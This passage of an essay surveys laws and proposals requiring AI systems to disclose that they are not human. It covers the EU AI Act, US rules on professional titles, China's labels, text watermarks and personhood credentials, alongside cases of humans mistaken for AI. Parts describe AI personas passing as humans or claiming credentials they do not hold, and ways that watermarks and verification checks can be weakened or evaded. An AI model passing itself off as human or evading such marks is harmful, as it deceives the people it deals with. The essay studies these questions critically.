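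The exception applies mainly where the audience is specialised or no human could be present. The Commission's examples include coding tools for professional developers, diagnostic systems for trained health staff, and characters in a single-player video game. The Commission holds that a provider can't rely on the exception if children, elderly people or others who may find the AI harder to recognise can use the system, as they can on almost any public website.

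On the Commission's reading, even an app that advertises itself as an AI chatbot should tell users that it is one. A court might find this too strict, because the Act refers to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, who would hardly need telling. But a missing notice can do more harm than an unnecessary one. It can leave a confused person trusting a machine as she would trust a clerk, while an unnecessary notice only takes up a line on the screen.

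The ring modulator that Schneier and Raghavan proposed would make an AI easier to recognize by making it sound like a Dalek. But the Commission doesn't accept sounds alone as disclosure, so a company that used the effect would have a harsh voice and still need the spoken sentence.

### Professional titles

A notice that "Emma" is an AI does not stop the persona from claiming a career it never had. Several American states have therefore passed separate rules on professional titles, mostly in health care.

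California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, extends the state's existing restrictions on health care titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. It also forbids terms and phrases in advertising or the system's output that imply a licensed human is providing the care or advice. The boards that license health professionals can act against violations. A company that offered Californian patients the neurosurgeon persona from Diep's audit, with its claims of a residency and thousands of operations, would be in serious legal trouble.

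Orrick reports that Tennessee has prohibited AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals since July 2026. Colorado's new law on conversational AI will cover health care, mental health, legal and dietary professionals.

These rules apply more clearly to "Dr Emma" than to "Emma from the wellbeing team", which claims no licence but may lead a worried customer to assume one. California's ban on *implying* a licence could cover the second name, but someone would have to argue that it does. None of these lists includes the financial adviser in Diep's audit, although people can lose their savings by trusting one. General laws on fraud and financial services may fill that gap.

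Rules on titles are also easier to apply than rules on humanlikeness, because an investigator can search a chat log for "Dr" or "licensed therapist" without working out what the user believed.

### Voices on the telephone

In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The following month, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone networks, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That law generally forbids calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice without the recipient's consent, and lets people sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful.

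Whether the ruling covers a call depends on how the caller produced the voice, however human it sounds. An American company that made calls to drivers like YunYou Freight's would need their consent first, whether or not the voice said "um". It would also have to identify the business responsible at the start of the call, but the ruling didn't require it to say that the voice was an AI's. The FCC proposed such a requirement in August 2024, with an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use the technology to make their own calls. The rule on unwanted calls doesn't protect the customer if she phones the helpdesk herself and Emma answers.

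The ruling also carries less weight than it once did, because the Supreme Court held in June 2025, in a case about faxed advertisements, that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of this law. A judge could now decide independently whether a voice that converses in real time is "artificial", though it would be hard to justify deciding that it isn't.

In the EU, a second rule may apply to cloned voices. The AI Act requires anyone who deploys a deepfake, which can include audio that imitates a real person, to disclose that it is artificial. A shop that gave Emma a willing employee's voice might therefore have its own duty to disclose, even if a supplier had built the chatbot.

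### China's labels and humanlike services

China has relied more on labelling. Rules in force since January 2023 require a conspicuous label on services such as chatbots and voice synthesis where they could confuse or mislead the public. More detailed measures followed in September 2025. For audio, they allow either a spoken notice or a rhythm. The accompanying national standard specifies the rhythm as short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI".

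The European Commission considers this kind of sound insufficient on its own. The Chinese signal works in any language and takes about a second, but only people who have learned it understand it. A European hearing it for the first time would probably mistake it for a fault on the line, though listeners in China might learn it quickly if every AI voice there used it.

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for humanlike AI services, meaning those that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft would require providers to tell users prominently that they are dealing with an AI, remind them when they show signs of dependence, and prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A parcel helpdesk would probably fall outside that definition, as it falls outside New York's.

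### Enforcement so far

There has been little enforcement of the laws written for this problem. The BOT Act has been in force for more than seven years and has led to no well-known penalty. Most of the others are too new to have been tested, including Article 50, which has applied for four months.

Authorities have done more with older laws. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, acted against JDI Dating, a company whose websites sent new members messages from fake, computer-generated profiles. Members had to pay to reply. The only sign that a profile was fake was a small symbol on its page, a "v" inside a "C" for "Virtual Cupid", which users were unlikely to notice or understand. The company agreed to pay $616,165.

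The same agency brought a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency complained that the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000, in an order that became final in 2025. The case concerned the title "lawyer", and nobody had mistaken the product for a human.

The New Hampshire calls led to the largest penalty. The FCC fined the political consultant behind them $6 million, though the violation was faking the caller ID. A phone company that carried the calls paid $1 million to settle. A New Hampshire jury later acquitted the consultant of criminal charges.

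Fines under Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). For smaller companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a shop with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000. If the shop earned an extra euro in each of 100,000 chats a year by passing Emma off as human, even the maximum fine would deter it only if its chance of being caught that year were above one in three.

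That chance may be higher than it sounds. In a few minutes, an inspector can open the chat, look for a notice and ask Emma whether she is human, without seeing the shop's instructions. A Californian prosecutor has to prove intent, which takes documents and perhaps witnesses. The EU's rule is therefore much easier to enforce against ordinary businesses, if national authorities choose to check. It will do far less about a romance scammer who works from abroad under a new name each week, because an inspector who finds the chat still has to find the person behind it.

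## How human names, speech and writing come to look artificial

Lawmakers wrote disclosure rules for AIs that pass for humans, so a notice can't do much for a human who is mistaken for an AI. If the shop's Emma is a real employee on the night shift and a customer refuses to believe it, typing "I'm a real person" won't help her much either, because an AI told to hide that it's an AI would type the same thing.

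A sign of AI loses value when humans start showing it, as well as when AIs stop. If 60% of AIs use a phrase and the share of humans who use it rises from 1% to 20%, its likelihood ratio falls from 60 to 3. People can also be suspected without showing any sign, because the people judging them have become quicker to say "AI".

### Doubts about real voices

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, looked for such a change with an online game. Players hear a clip in English, say whether it is real or fake, and then see the answer. The results cover 35,532 judgments by 1,768 people, with fakes from 138 speech systems. Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2021) ran the game earlier with 472 players and 13 systems.

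The first two rows of the table are the published results, and the others follow from them.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings judged real | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Fakes judged fake | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| "Fake" verdicts, if half the clips are fake | 50% | 54% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| Likelihood ratio of the verdict "fake" | 2.7 | 2.0 |

Müller and Choong are right that people increasingly distrust real speech, but their conclusion that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech doesn't follow. If listeners had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes as well. With their old ability (a d′ of 1.21), people who reject 36% of real recordings should catch about 80% of the fakes, but these players caught 71%.

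With a d′ of 0.92 and no bias toward either answer, players would have accepted about 68% of the real recordings. By that estimate, roughly 5 percentage points of the 8.6-point fall come from a harder task and the other 3.6 from greater readiness to say "fake".

Even the smaller part may not reflect a change in the public, because the two samples aren't fully comparable. The real clips in 2021 came from one collection, while those in 2026 came from three, and some of the 2026 clips may have sounded odder. The earlier study also excluded anyone who played fewer than ten rounds, while the later one excluded only those who played fewer than five. Players get better with practice (67% right in their first five rounds, 71% among those who had played more than 15), so the later sample probably contains more beginners.

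The better fakes in the game could also have caused the doubt. In Lavan and colleagues' experiment, listeners judged far fewer of the same real recordings to be human when they heard them among clones instead of generic AI voices. Someone who has just mistaken three fakes for people will hesitate over the next real clip, but may still trust a voice on the phone. Playing the same real recordings among the same fakes to new listeners every year would help show whether people are becoming more doubtful of real voices even when the fakes don't improve.

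A verdict with a likelihood ratio of 2 is a poor basis for accusing someone of being an AI. If one caller in ten were an AI, more than four in five of the callers that a listener this accurate judged to be AIs would be human.

### Call-centre staff who have to prove they are human

Outside the laboratory, the evidence consists of individual reports. In June 2025, Bloomberg interviewed Jessica Lindsey, who answers calls for the outsourcing company Concentrix. According to the interview, quoted in Slashdot's *Call Center Workers Are Tired of Being Mistaken for AI*, customers ask her whether she is an AI or shout "Speak to a representative!" at her. Many have just struggled through an automated menu before they hear her read from a script approved by American Express.

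Their mistake is understandable, since Bhatti and colleagues' listeners also often thought that men reading from a script were AIs. Lindsey could probably convince more people by speaking freely, but she doesn't control the script.

Workers in Australia, Canada and Greece described similar calls, according to a summary of the report on Slashdot. A caller quizzed a man named Seth about his fishing rod, apparently to see whether he would malfunction. Sarah, a government employee, said she got such calls three or four times a month. These accounts don't show what share of callers are suspicious, because nobody counted the calls that went normally.

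Outsource Accelerator's *'Are you human?'* reports that some agents giggle or cough to show that they are human. This works only on customers who believe that AIs can't do the same. The unexpected question from Seth's caller is a better test because it checks what an agent says as well as how the agent sounds, though a model with an invented biography could also describe a fishing rod.

People also have real experience of AI callers to draw on. In May 2026 the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, described how an AI "real estate assistant" named Daniel phoned a radio host in Brisbane, who took several minutes to realise it was an AI. After a call like that, she would naturally wonder whether the next friendly stranger who wanted to discuss property was also an AI. If she then hangs up on a human estate agent, Daniel's operator loses nothing.

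### What happened to the name Alexa

People who share a name with a product may be treated like that product, even though nobody mistakes them for it. For example, other children may treat a six-year-old called Alexa like a smart speaker.

Parents in the United States have almost stopped naming babies Alexa. Official figures published by Statista show that the number of newborn Alexas fell from 6,052 in 2015, when Amazon's smart speaker became widely available, to 348 in 2024. Baby Names Report's *Alexa*, which draws on the same records, gives 243 for 2025, a fall of 96% in ten years. Much of the fall came early. Roberts (2018), in *Fewer Parents Are Naming Baby Girls “Alexa”*, reported a drop of 36% between 2015 and 2017.

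The timing strongly suggests that Amazon's speaker made Alexa less popular as a name, though names go out of fashion for many reasons and Alexa had been popular for years, with an earlier peak in 2006. In England and Wales, where the speaker went on sale in 2016, the name fell from 167th place that year to 920th in 2019. Emma, which is not the name of any famous device, was still the third most popular girls' name in the United States in 2025, according to the Social Security Administration.

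Accounts from people called Alexa and their families suggest why other parents avoided the name. In the BBC's *Parents of children called Alexa challenge Amazon*, a mother says that pupils and even teachers made so many jokes about her teenage daughter's name that the girl stopped wanting to introduce herself. The family legally changed her name and moved her to a new school. A woman in Hamburg says someone comments whenever she gives her name at the start of a presentation. The South China Morning Post reported that some people called Alexa had also experienced sexual harassment phrased as commands to the device.

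Journalists and campaigners hear from those who suffer most, so these accounts don't show how a typical person named Alexa fares. Amazon replied that it was saddened and that customers could choose another wake word, such as "Echo" or "Computer". But a child's family can't change the setting on other people's devices, and the owners of those devices have little reason to do so.

As parents stop naming their daughters Alexa, the name becomes stronger evidence of a machine, because fewer humans have it. In thirty years, an email signed "Alexa" will rarely come from a young American, and the women who still have the name will more often have to explain that they are human.

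### Elias, Elara and other names that chatbots overuse

Readers also treat certain names in a story as a clue to whether an AI wrote it. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four language models for *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, using simple requests such as "Write a story". A character called Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. Just over half of the stories mentioned a lighthouse.

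"Elias" made up about 2,400 of every million words in these stories, compared with 2.7 in a collection of 2,700 recent novels, a ratio of 900. That isn't the likelihood ratio for a whole book, because a few novels with a hero called Elias could account for nearly all of the roughly 775 times the name appears in the collection. But even if 1% of human stories had an Elias, the likelihood ratio for a story written in response to such a bare request would be about 26.

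The pattern didn't come from ordinary fiction. For one model with public training data, only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used in the later stages of training contained any of the 11 most typical words. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from adult content and copyrighted characters, and so towards harmless stories about lighthouse keepers.

These names have since spread well beyond chatbots. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* found an Elias Thorne in self-published books, on YouTube and on fake news sites. On a text adventure forum, the thread *Beneath the Exhibition and "Elara Voss"* questioned a competition game because one of its characters had that name. The competition banned AI-written text but allowed AI for brainstorming, so the author might have followed the rules and written every sentence even if a chatbot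 suggested the name.

The clue is also easy to remove. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested several methods on 20 models and 44,782 stories. Giving a model a list of forbidden names mostly made it overuse other names, many of them invented. A more elaborate method cut the chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%. The model wrote the story with blanks for the names and proposed several sets of names, and a program favoured sets whose names hadn't already turned up often.

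Someone who sells AI-written novels can therefore remove the name Elara in an afternoon, but a novelist who gave it to her heroine in 2015 has to keep it for the rest of the series.

### Words that people pick up from chatbots

People can also start to talk like chatbots. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* that words typical of AI writing, such as "significant", were becoming more frequent in machine-learning papers and in conference talks. But speakers often read out prepared text, and a chatbot may have written some of it.

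Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied unscripted podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. The latest version covers 737,083 hours of conversation. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they estimated how often podcasters would have said it without ChatGPT, using other words that had followed the same trend until ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above that estimate in the second year. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though only 13 of those increases were clear.

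An experiment with 496 people supports the idea that chatbots can cause such changes. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". They then did unrelated puzzles for three minutes and described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary. People pick up words from one another in much the same way, but a single model can talk to millions of people at once.

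"Delve" then fell out of favour. By spring 2026 its use was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts, and 35% below in a sample of podcasts on all subjects. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid it once it became known as an AI word, although "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed common.

People's growing use of words associated with AI affects detection much less than changes in how AIs write. If AIs used a word 20 times as often as humans, a 44% rise among humans would only cut the ratio to about 14. Later OpenAI models, however, remove "delve" when they edit text and use it less than human writers do, so a reader who still treats the word as proof of AI may be accusing human writers. Someone who learned formal English from textbooks is more likely to be wrongly accused than someone who grew up speaking it, and may not know that the word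 now raises suspicion.

### Writers accused of using AI

A call-centre worker accused of being an AI knows that the customer is wrong, but outsiders usually can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote a book.

Global Voices (2026) described unproven allegations that a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize had used AI. The accusers relied on Pangram, an AI detector, which also rated a judge's short description of the winning story "AI-assisted". One member of the Global Voices community objected that AI learned from good human writing, so it is hardly surprising if good human writing resembles AI writing. This is a sound warning to readers who treat polish as a sign of AI, but a weaker objection to a detector, because software can pick up statistical differences that few readers notice.

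Readers can be just as confident when they defend a writer. Fans of the novel *Daggermouth* defended its author after an article in The Atlantic discussed a study suggesting, again on Pangram's evidence, that AI had partly written the book. One reader insisted that the characters "can only have been written by an actual human being", in a post collected by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website about AI and copyright. Such certainty is weak evidence, because readers in experiments have been poor at telling AI writing from human writing. A detector's verdict isn't proof either. If it wrongly flagged only one human-written book in 1,000, a check of 100,000 such books would still put 100 innocent authors under suspicion.

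Some people fear being accused of using AI even though nobody has accused them. The writer Judy L. Mohr (2026) sees self-published authors worrying about their favourite punctuation, or about publishing six books a year. She knows romance novelists whose contracts require that pace and who kept it without AI.

An author who wants to clear her name needs evidence that an AI user would find hard to produce. One writer in the *Daggermouth* posts calls her own work "fully human-written", but an AI user could easily say the same. She also invites people to follow the book as she writes it, which is more convincing, though someone could still copy a chatbot's text by hand in front of a camera. Old drafts and notes help too, but an honest writer may have thrown hers away.

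### When "AI or human?" has more than one answer

Some disputes over AI use are hard to settle because both sides are partly right. The novelist Mia Ballard's book disappeared from shops after readers accused her of using AI. She denied it and said that an editor she had hired was responsible, according to a Futurism report quoted by Mind Matters. If her account is true, the book contains AI-written text even though she did not use AI herself.

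A Jezebel writer complained that a publisher wouldn't deny that the pen name Dani Francis hid an AI, but then asked what counts as using AI. An author might, for example, use ChatGPT only to plan her writing schedule.

Many employees now send customers replies drafted by an AI, and EU law treats such a reply as the employee's own if they have properly reviewed it. Call centres also use software that changes an agent's accent as they speak. The American company Sanas sells one such program, and the outsourcing company Teleperformance has used it for agents in India.

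| Situation | Who or what chose the words | "Am I dealing with a human?" |
|---|---|---|
| An employee corrects an AI's draft and sends it | Both | Yes, though an AI wrote much of the text |
| An employee sends AI replies without reading them | The AI | In name only |
| Software alters an agent's accent | The agent | Yes, though part of the voice is artificial |
| An owner gives an AI agent a topic to post about | The AI, within the owner's instructions | Not directly |
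| A person posts from an AI agent's account | The person | Yes, despite the label |

If the accent software leaves a slight metallic edge on an agent's voice, a customer may correctly notice that the sound is artificial and then wrongly accuse the agent of being a machine. The agent can truthfully say she is a real person, but not that this is how she talks. Employers usually decide whether agents use the software. Some agents may welcome it because it spares them abuse about their accents, while others may resent having to hide where they come from.

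The best question for a customer to ask depends on what she wants to know. If her parcel is missing, she mainly needs someone with the authority to send another, and it hardly matters who drafted the apology. If a stranger is consoling her about a death, she may care a great deal whether anyone felt what the message expresses, and an employee who pasted it in has misled her even though he is human. In that case, "Did you write this yourself?" would be a better question than "Are you human?"

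### People who pose as AI agents

A claim to be an AI is normally credible because people seldom gain by making it falsely. Moltbook, a forum that opened on 28 January 2026, was an exception. It admitted only AI agents as members and let humans watch. Within days its agents appeared to have founded a religion and drafted manifestos against humanity, and screenshots spread around the world. Anyone who could pass off a striking post as an agent's could reach a large audience, and some people had products or cryptocurrencies to promote.

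The security company Wiz reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that Moltbook had no way of checking whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a simple script, and that its 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people. A Wiz researcher told the Associated Press that he had his own agent register a million accounts (Huamani 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*).

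Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. Most agents started up at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read and post. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours, give or take an hour, scores about 0.25. An account that posts four times in a quarter of an hour and again two days later scores well above 1, which suggests that a person stepped in.

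Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% above 1. Li traced six of the viral episodes and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. After a security breach closed the site for 44 hours, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Accounts with irregular timing came back first, as one would expect if their owners were paying closer attention.

Irregular timing is still weak evidence about any single account. Many of these agents ran on their owners' computers, so an agent on a laptop that its owner shuts at night would also post at uneven intervals. A "human-influenced" post was also not necessarily written by a human, since the owner may only have told the agent to post something at that moment.

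Even an agent that acted on a perfectly regular schedule was following a human's plan. Owners describe an agent's beliefs, personality and posting habits in files that it reads, so *When Agents Talk* (2026) calls it a "programmable persona" rather than an independent actor. MIT Technology Review, quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026), called the result "more puppetry than autonomy". That slightly overstates the owner's control, since an owner who writes "be curious about religion" hasn't written the sermon that follows. Similarly, Emma's shop gives her instructions but doesn't write what she tells customers.

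Researchers who use such a forum to study AI behaviour need to know whether AIs wrote the posts. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) acknowledges that nobody on the project checked whether all the accounts were non-human, and limits its findings to text that looks agent-like. A stricter entrance test wouldn't fully solve this, because even if a forum demanded an answer faster than anyone can type, a person could have a chatbot pass the test and then write the posts himself.

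## The argument for requiring machines to carry a distinguishing mark

Some people posed as AI agents on Moltbook, but machines pass for people far more often. Before most of today's disclosure laws existed, two writers proposed making it illegal for machines to pass for people. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, did so in the essay "Turing's Red Flag" (2016), and the American philosopher Daniel Dennett did so in "The Problem with Counterfeit People", which *The Atlantic* published in 2023.

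Neither of them numbered the steps, but both proposals need the same five premises:

1. People have a strong interest in knowing whether they are dealing with a machine.
2. They can't reliably find out on their own.
3. Makers can give machines a mark that people notice and understand.
4. Enough of the machines that people meet will carry it.
5. The mark does more good than harm.

If all five are true, there is a good case for a law that requires the mark.

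### A red flag and a forged banknote

In 1865 the British Parliament required someone to walk ahead of every motor vehicle with a red flag. Walsh thinks that law went too far, but he approves of warning the public while a technology is unfamiliar. He proposes a law that would require designers to make autonomous systems hard to mistake for anything else, and every system to identify itself at the start of an interaction. This would apply even between machines, so a car dealer's bot would have to identify itself to a bot that someone sends to buy a car. A self-driving car might have special plates or a flashing magenta light.

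Dennett compared machines that pass for people to forged money, which harms everyone who relies on the currency. He feared that such machines would manipulate voters until their consent meant little. According to the extracts in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he wanted a watermark modelled on the EURion constellation, a pattern on banknotes that many photocopiers recognise. Phones, computers and televisions would detect the watermark and interrupt the fake with a warning. Makers would be liable for any misuse of their products, and anyone who disabled the watermark would face "horrific penalties".

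Walsh mostly worries about particular mistakes, such as a driver misjudging a self-driving car or a dementia patient taking a machine for a friend. He accepts that society may repeal his law once AI is familiar. For Dennett, familiarity wouldn't help, because people who knew that half of all banknotes were forged still couldn't use them.

Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called Dennett's essay alarmist. Even a reader who doubts Dennett's forecast can support a duty to disclose, because the ordinary mistakes Walsh describes are reason enough. Walsh's history of the motor car supports him less than he suggests. He cites 134,000 serious injuries on British roads in 1926, but most of the victims surely knew what a car was, so slower traffic would have helped them more than a warning flag.

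### Whether it matters who wrote the answer

Some people hold that a good answer is good whoever wrote it. If Emma gives the right delivery date, learning that she is an AI doesn't change when the parcel arrives. The knowledge can even mislead people. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that British adults thought the same article less accurate when it had an AI label. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on images, people believed true claims less when the supporting image had an AI label.

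But a customer often can't check an answer, and then its source is some of the best evidence she has of its accuracy. She may also care about the source for other reasons. Walsh suspects that most online poker players would want to know if an opponent was a machine that never tires, and says his own emotional response to a text would depend on whether a human wrote it. He is less sure about stock prices and weather maps. The first premise therefore holds for advice, games and friendship, but is weak for routine information.

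Some philosophers who commented on Daily Nous raised a more awkward objection for Dennett. He had argued for decades that people should treat a system as having beliefs and desires whenever this helps to predict what it does. One reader asked on what principle he could object to treating a chatbot as a person if doing so is useful. Others replied that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person. A chess player can predict a program's moves by assuming that it wants to protect its queen, without taking it for a human. The reply succeeds. It also matters who finds the pretence useful, because a shop may gain from a customer's mistake about Emma while the customer loses.

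The experiments on voices and chats strongly support the second premise. Detection software would not fully replace required marks. It does better than most people, but it makes many mistakes on short conversations, and hardly anyone has it running when the phone rings.

### A mark that people notice and understand

Part of Dennett's proposal is now being put into practice. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* announced a watermark for text from future Claude models, to comply with EU law. Other large developers have signed the same code of practice as Anthropic and plan their own watermarks.

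A language model often has several equally good words to choose from, and normally a random number settles the choice. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words settle it instead. Suppose, to simplify, that there are always two candidates. Text from elsewhere will match the key half the time by chance. If a long answer contains 20 such choices and all of them match, the chance of a coincidence is about one in a million. But a short apology from Emma might contain only three, and one in eight human-written apologies would match on all three.

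The watermark is invisible, so a customer can't detect it in Emma's messages without software that can check the key. Each developer has its own key, so a text without Claude's watermark may come from a human or from another company's model. A positive result can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited, and a complete rewrite removes the mark. An operator can also weaken the mark by accident. Anthropic warns that some older models may not reliably produce it if a developer changes the settings that control randomness in word choice.

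United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* describes the policy as narrower than the news coverage suggested, and the policy is far from what Dennett had in mind. A photocopier can look for one pattern on a banknote, but a phone would need access to every developer's key or detection service, and it would still miss most short messages.

A visible notice avoids these problems, but people may come to ignore one that appears above every chat, as many do with cookie banners. This is a good argument against reminding people every few minutes, but a weaker one against a single notice at the start or one that appears only when something changes, such as an AI taking over from a human. A mark in the voice itself, like the ring modulator, is harder to overlook because the listener can't close it.

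People also have to understand what the mark means. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on labels in social media, distinguishes labels that describe how someone produced a post from labels that warn it may mislead. Readers confuse the two. The study of image labels suggests that some participants took "AI-generated" as a sign of misinformation, which would explain why they doubted true claims. "You are chatting with an AI" is probably easier to understand than a label on a photograph, because it answers a question the customer may already have.

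### What people make of a missing mark

Fraudsters won't carry the mark. If everyone else does, their unmarked machines may seem more trustworthy than before.

Psychologists have found something similar with warnings about false news. When only some posts have a warning, readers find the others more believable, which researchers call the *implied truth effect*. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that this happens even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. A campaign to remind people that an unmarked voice can still be an AI might therefore achieve little.

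It is less clear how far the effect carries over to AI marks, which, unlike warnings about false news, concern who or what is making a claim rather than whether it is true. The evidence on AI labels is also mixed. In the image study, labels on AI images made people more likely to believe misleading images that didn't involve AI, but an earlier experiment by Altay and Gilardi found no such effect with headlines. None of this research tested what people conclude about an unmarked caller.

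A marking rule can give false reassurance even to people who reason quite well. Suppose that AIs make 300 of 1,000 calls, that scammers' AIs make 15 of those, and that all the human callers are honest. With no marks, 30% of calls come from an AI and 1.5% are scams. Once the 285 calls from honest AIs carry a mark, 715 unmarked calls remain, and 15 of them are scams. Someone who answers an unmarked call can now be 98% sure that the caller is human, but the risk of a scam has risen slightly, to 2.1%, so she would be wrong to relax because the caller is probably human.

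There are two replies to this objection. First, people already tend to assume that an unlabelled stranger is human, and scammers already exploit this, so the mark may add little to that confidence. Second, an unlabelled AI today may belong to a shop that never thought about labelling it, but if honest operators all used the mark, a bank or phone company that caught an unmarked AI would have good reason to block it at once.

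The fourth premise requires nearly every honest operator to comply, though not every fraudster, because people can infer little from a missing mark if half of the honest operators leave it off. Some operators would find this easy. *Unspectacular Feed* cites research in which a plain AI label had little effect on whether people meant to engage with a post, so a social media company may lose almost nothing by labelling, but a telephone seller may lose a great deal and will need monitoring.

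Dennett would have put the duty on the makers of AI as well. This would affect scammers who use a commercial service, but not those who run a model on their own computers, who may be able to delete the watermarking step from the code.

### What the mark would cost

Walsh admitted that some machines might do more good if people took them for human, such as characters in interactive fiction or companions for the elderly. Readers of fiction lose little from a notice before the story starts, since they can choose to ignore it while they read. Dementia patients are a much harder case, because those who might gain most from the illusion are often the least able to consent to it. A family might reasonably choose it for a parent who gets upset at every reminder that the companion is a machine, but the company that sells the companion shouldn't make that choice for them.

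The mark would also hinder some research. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) points out that Turing's imitation game depends on a machine that people can mistake for a human, and Walsh accepted that his law would cause trouble for such tests. An exemption for research would solve most of this problem.

Dennett's version would be far more burdensome. He wanted to outlaw "passing along" counterfeit people as well as making them, which would cover a grandfather who forwards a convincing fake video to his family. A fair law would punish only those who knew the video was fake, but prosecutors would then have to prove what the sender knew. Severe penalties might also frighten people who use synthetic speech because they can't speak. The fifth premise is easy to accept for a one-line notice from a business, but much harder to accept for a criminal law that covers everyone who shares a clip.

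### Marking humans instead

If fraudsters leave marks off their machines, another option is to mark humans instead. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a digital credential that would let people show they are real without showing who they are. The proposal relies on the researchers' view that AI couldn't pass for a person offline or break the best cryptography.

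The credential would work like this:

1. A person gives an issuer, such as a government, evidence that at some point required her physical presence. A passport would do, and so would an iris scan.
2. The issuer checks that it hasn't already given her a credential, then puts one on her phone.
3. When a website asks for proof, her phone sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic message that shows she has a valid credential without revealing which one.
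4. The website receives a pseudonym that works only there. It can recognise her if she comes back, but neither the website nor the issuer can use the credential to follow her to other sites.
5. The credential expires, or the issuer checks her again from time to time, which makes theft and resale less worthwhile.

A valid proof shows that the issuer once accepted someone as a real person and that whoever is using the account has access to that person's credential. It doesn't show that that person is at the keyboard, is honest or wrote the message. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could verify a dating profile and then hand it to an AI. They also expect that if a website doesn't limit how often someone can use one credential, there will be "authentication farms", where people verify accounts for bots all day.

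The benefit comes mainly from that limit. A romance scammer might run 500 profiles on a dating site today. If the site allowed one profile per credential and he had credentials from three issuers, he could run only three, unless he bought or stole more. He would probably have fewer victims, though each would be harmed as much as before. If the site banned him, he couldn't come back the next morning under a new name.

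The same credential would be less useful to a real Emma on the night shift. It could support a badge next to her name. But a shop could have one employee verify the account and then let an AI answer from it, so the customer would still have to trust the shop about who was typing.

Marking humans has one advantage over marking machines. A scammer can avoid a machine mark by doing nothing, but he has to obtain a human mark, and each additional one takes effort or money.

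World, formerly Worldcoin, runs the largest system of this kind. Its co-founder Sam Altman also heads OpenAI, where some of the paper's authors worked, though the paper endorses no particular system. Adler and colleagues put World's sign-ups at 6 million in July 2024. By April 2026 the company claimed about 17.9 million, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Tinder was extending a trial of World's check from Japan to the United States, and DocuSign was testing it on people who sign documents. Singal reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026) that World added tools for banks in October.

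World offers three levels of proof: a selfie, a government document, or a visit to an "orb" that scans the iris. Each business chooses which level to require, so a "verified" badge may mean much less on one site than on another. Adler and colleagues had already warned that AI could fake selfies, even those showing a matching driving licence. World's app is now available in more than 150 countries, but what the company calls Proof of Human still requires a visit to an orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

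The check that World built for Zoom calls shows that the face on the screen belongs to the expected person, as well as that someone is human. According to CMOtech, the picture from the person's orb visit, a new selfie and the video in the meeting must all match. This is useful against someone who impersonates a company's finance director. But the check doesn't analyse sound, so it can't establish whether the voice is real, and it can't detect whether a chatbot is supplying the answers.

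### Credentials for AI agents

An AI agent can be open about being an AI and still deceive people about whom it works for. Adler and colleagues give the example of a buyer who sends several agents to make low offers for the same item, so that the seller thinks it is worth little. Truthfully disclosing that each agent is an AI wouldn't help the seller. If every agent had to prove a link to a personhood credential, the marketplace could see that one person was behind them all without learning who that person was.

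Businesses are developing several kinds of proof for agents, and they are easy to confuse:

| Credential | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A signed request, as in Web Bot Auth | Which operator's key signed the request | Which user the agent is working for |
| A link to a personhood credential | Some real person stands behind the agent | Who that is, and whether they are paying attention |
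| A record of human approval | A verified person approved a particular action | Whether they read what they approved |

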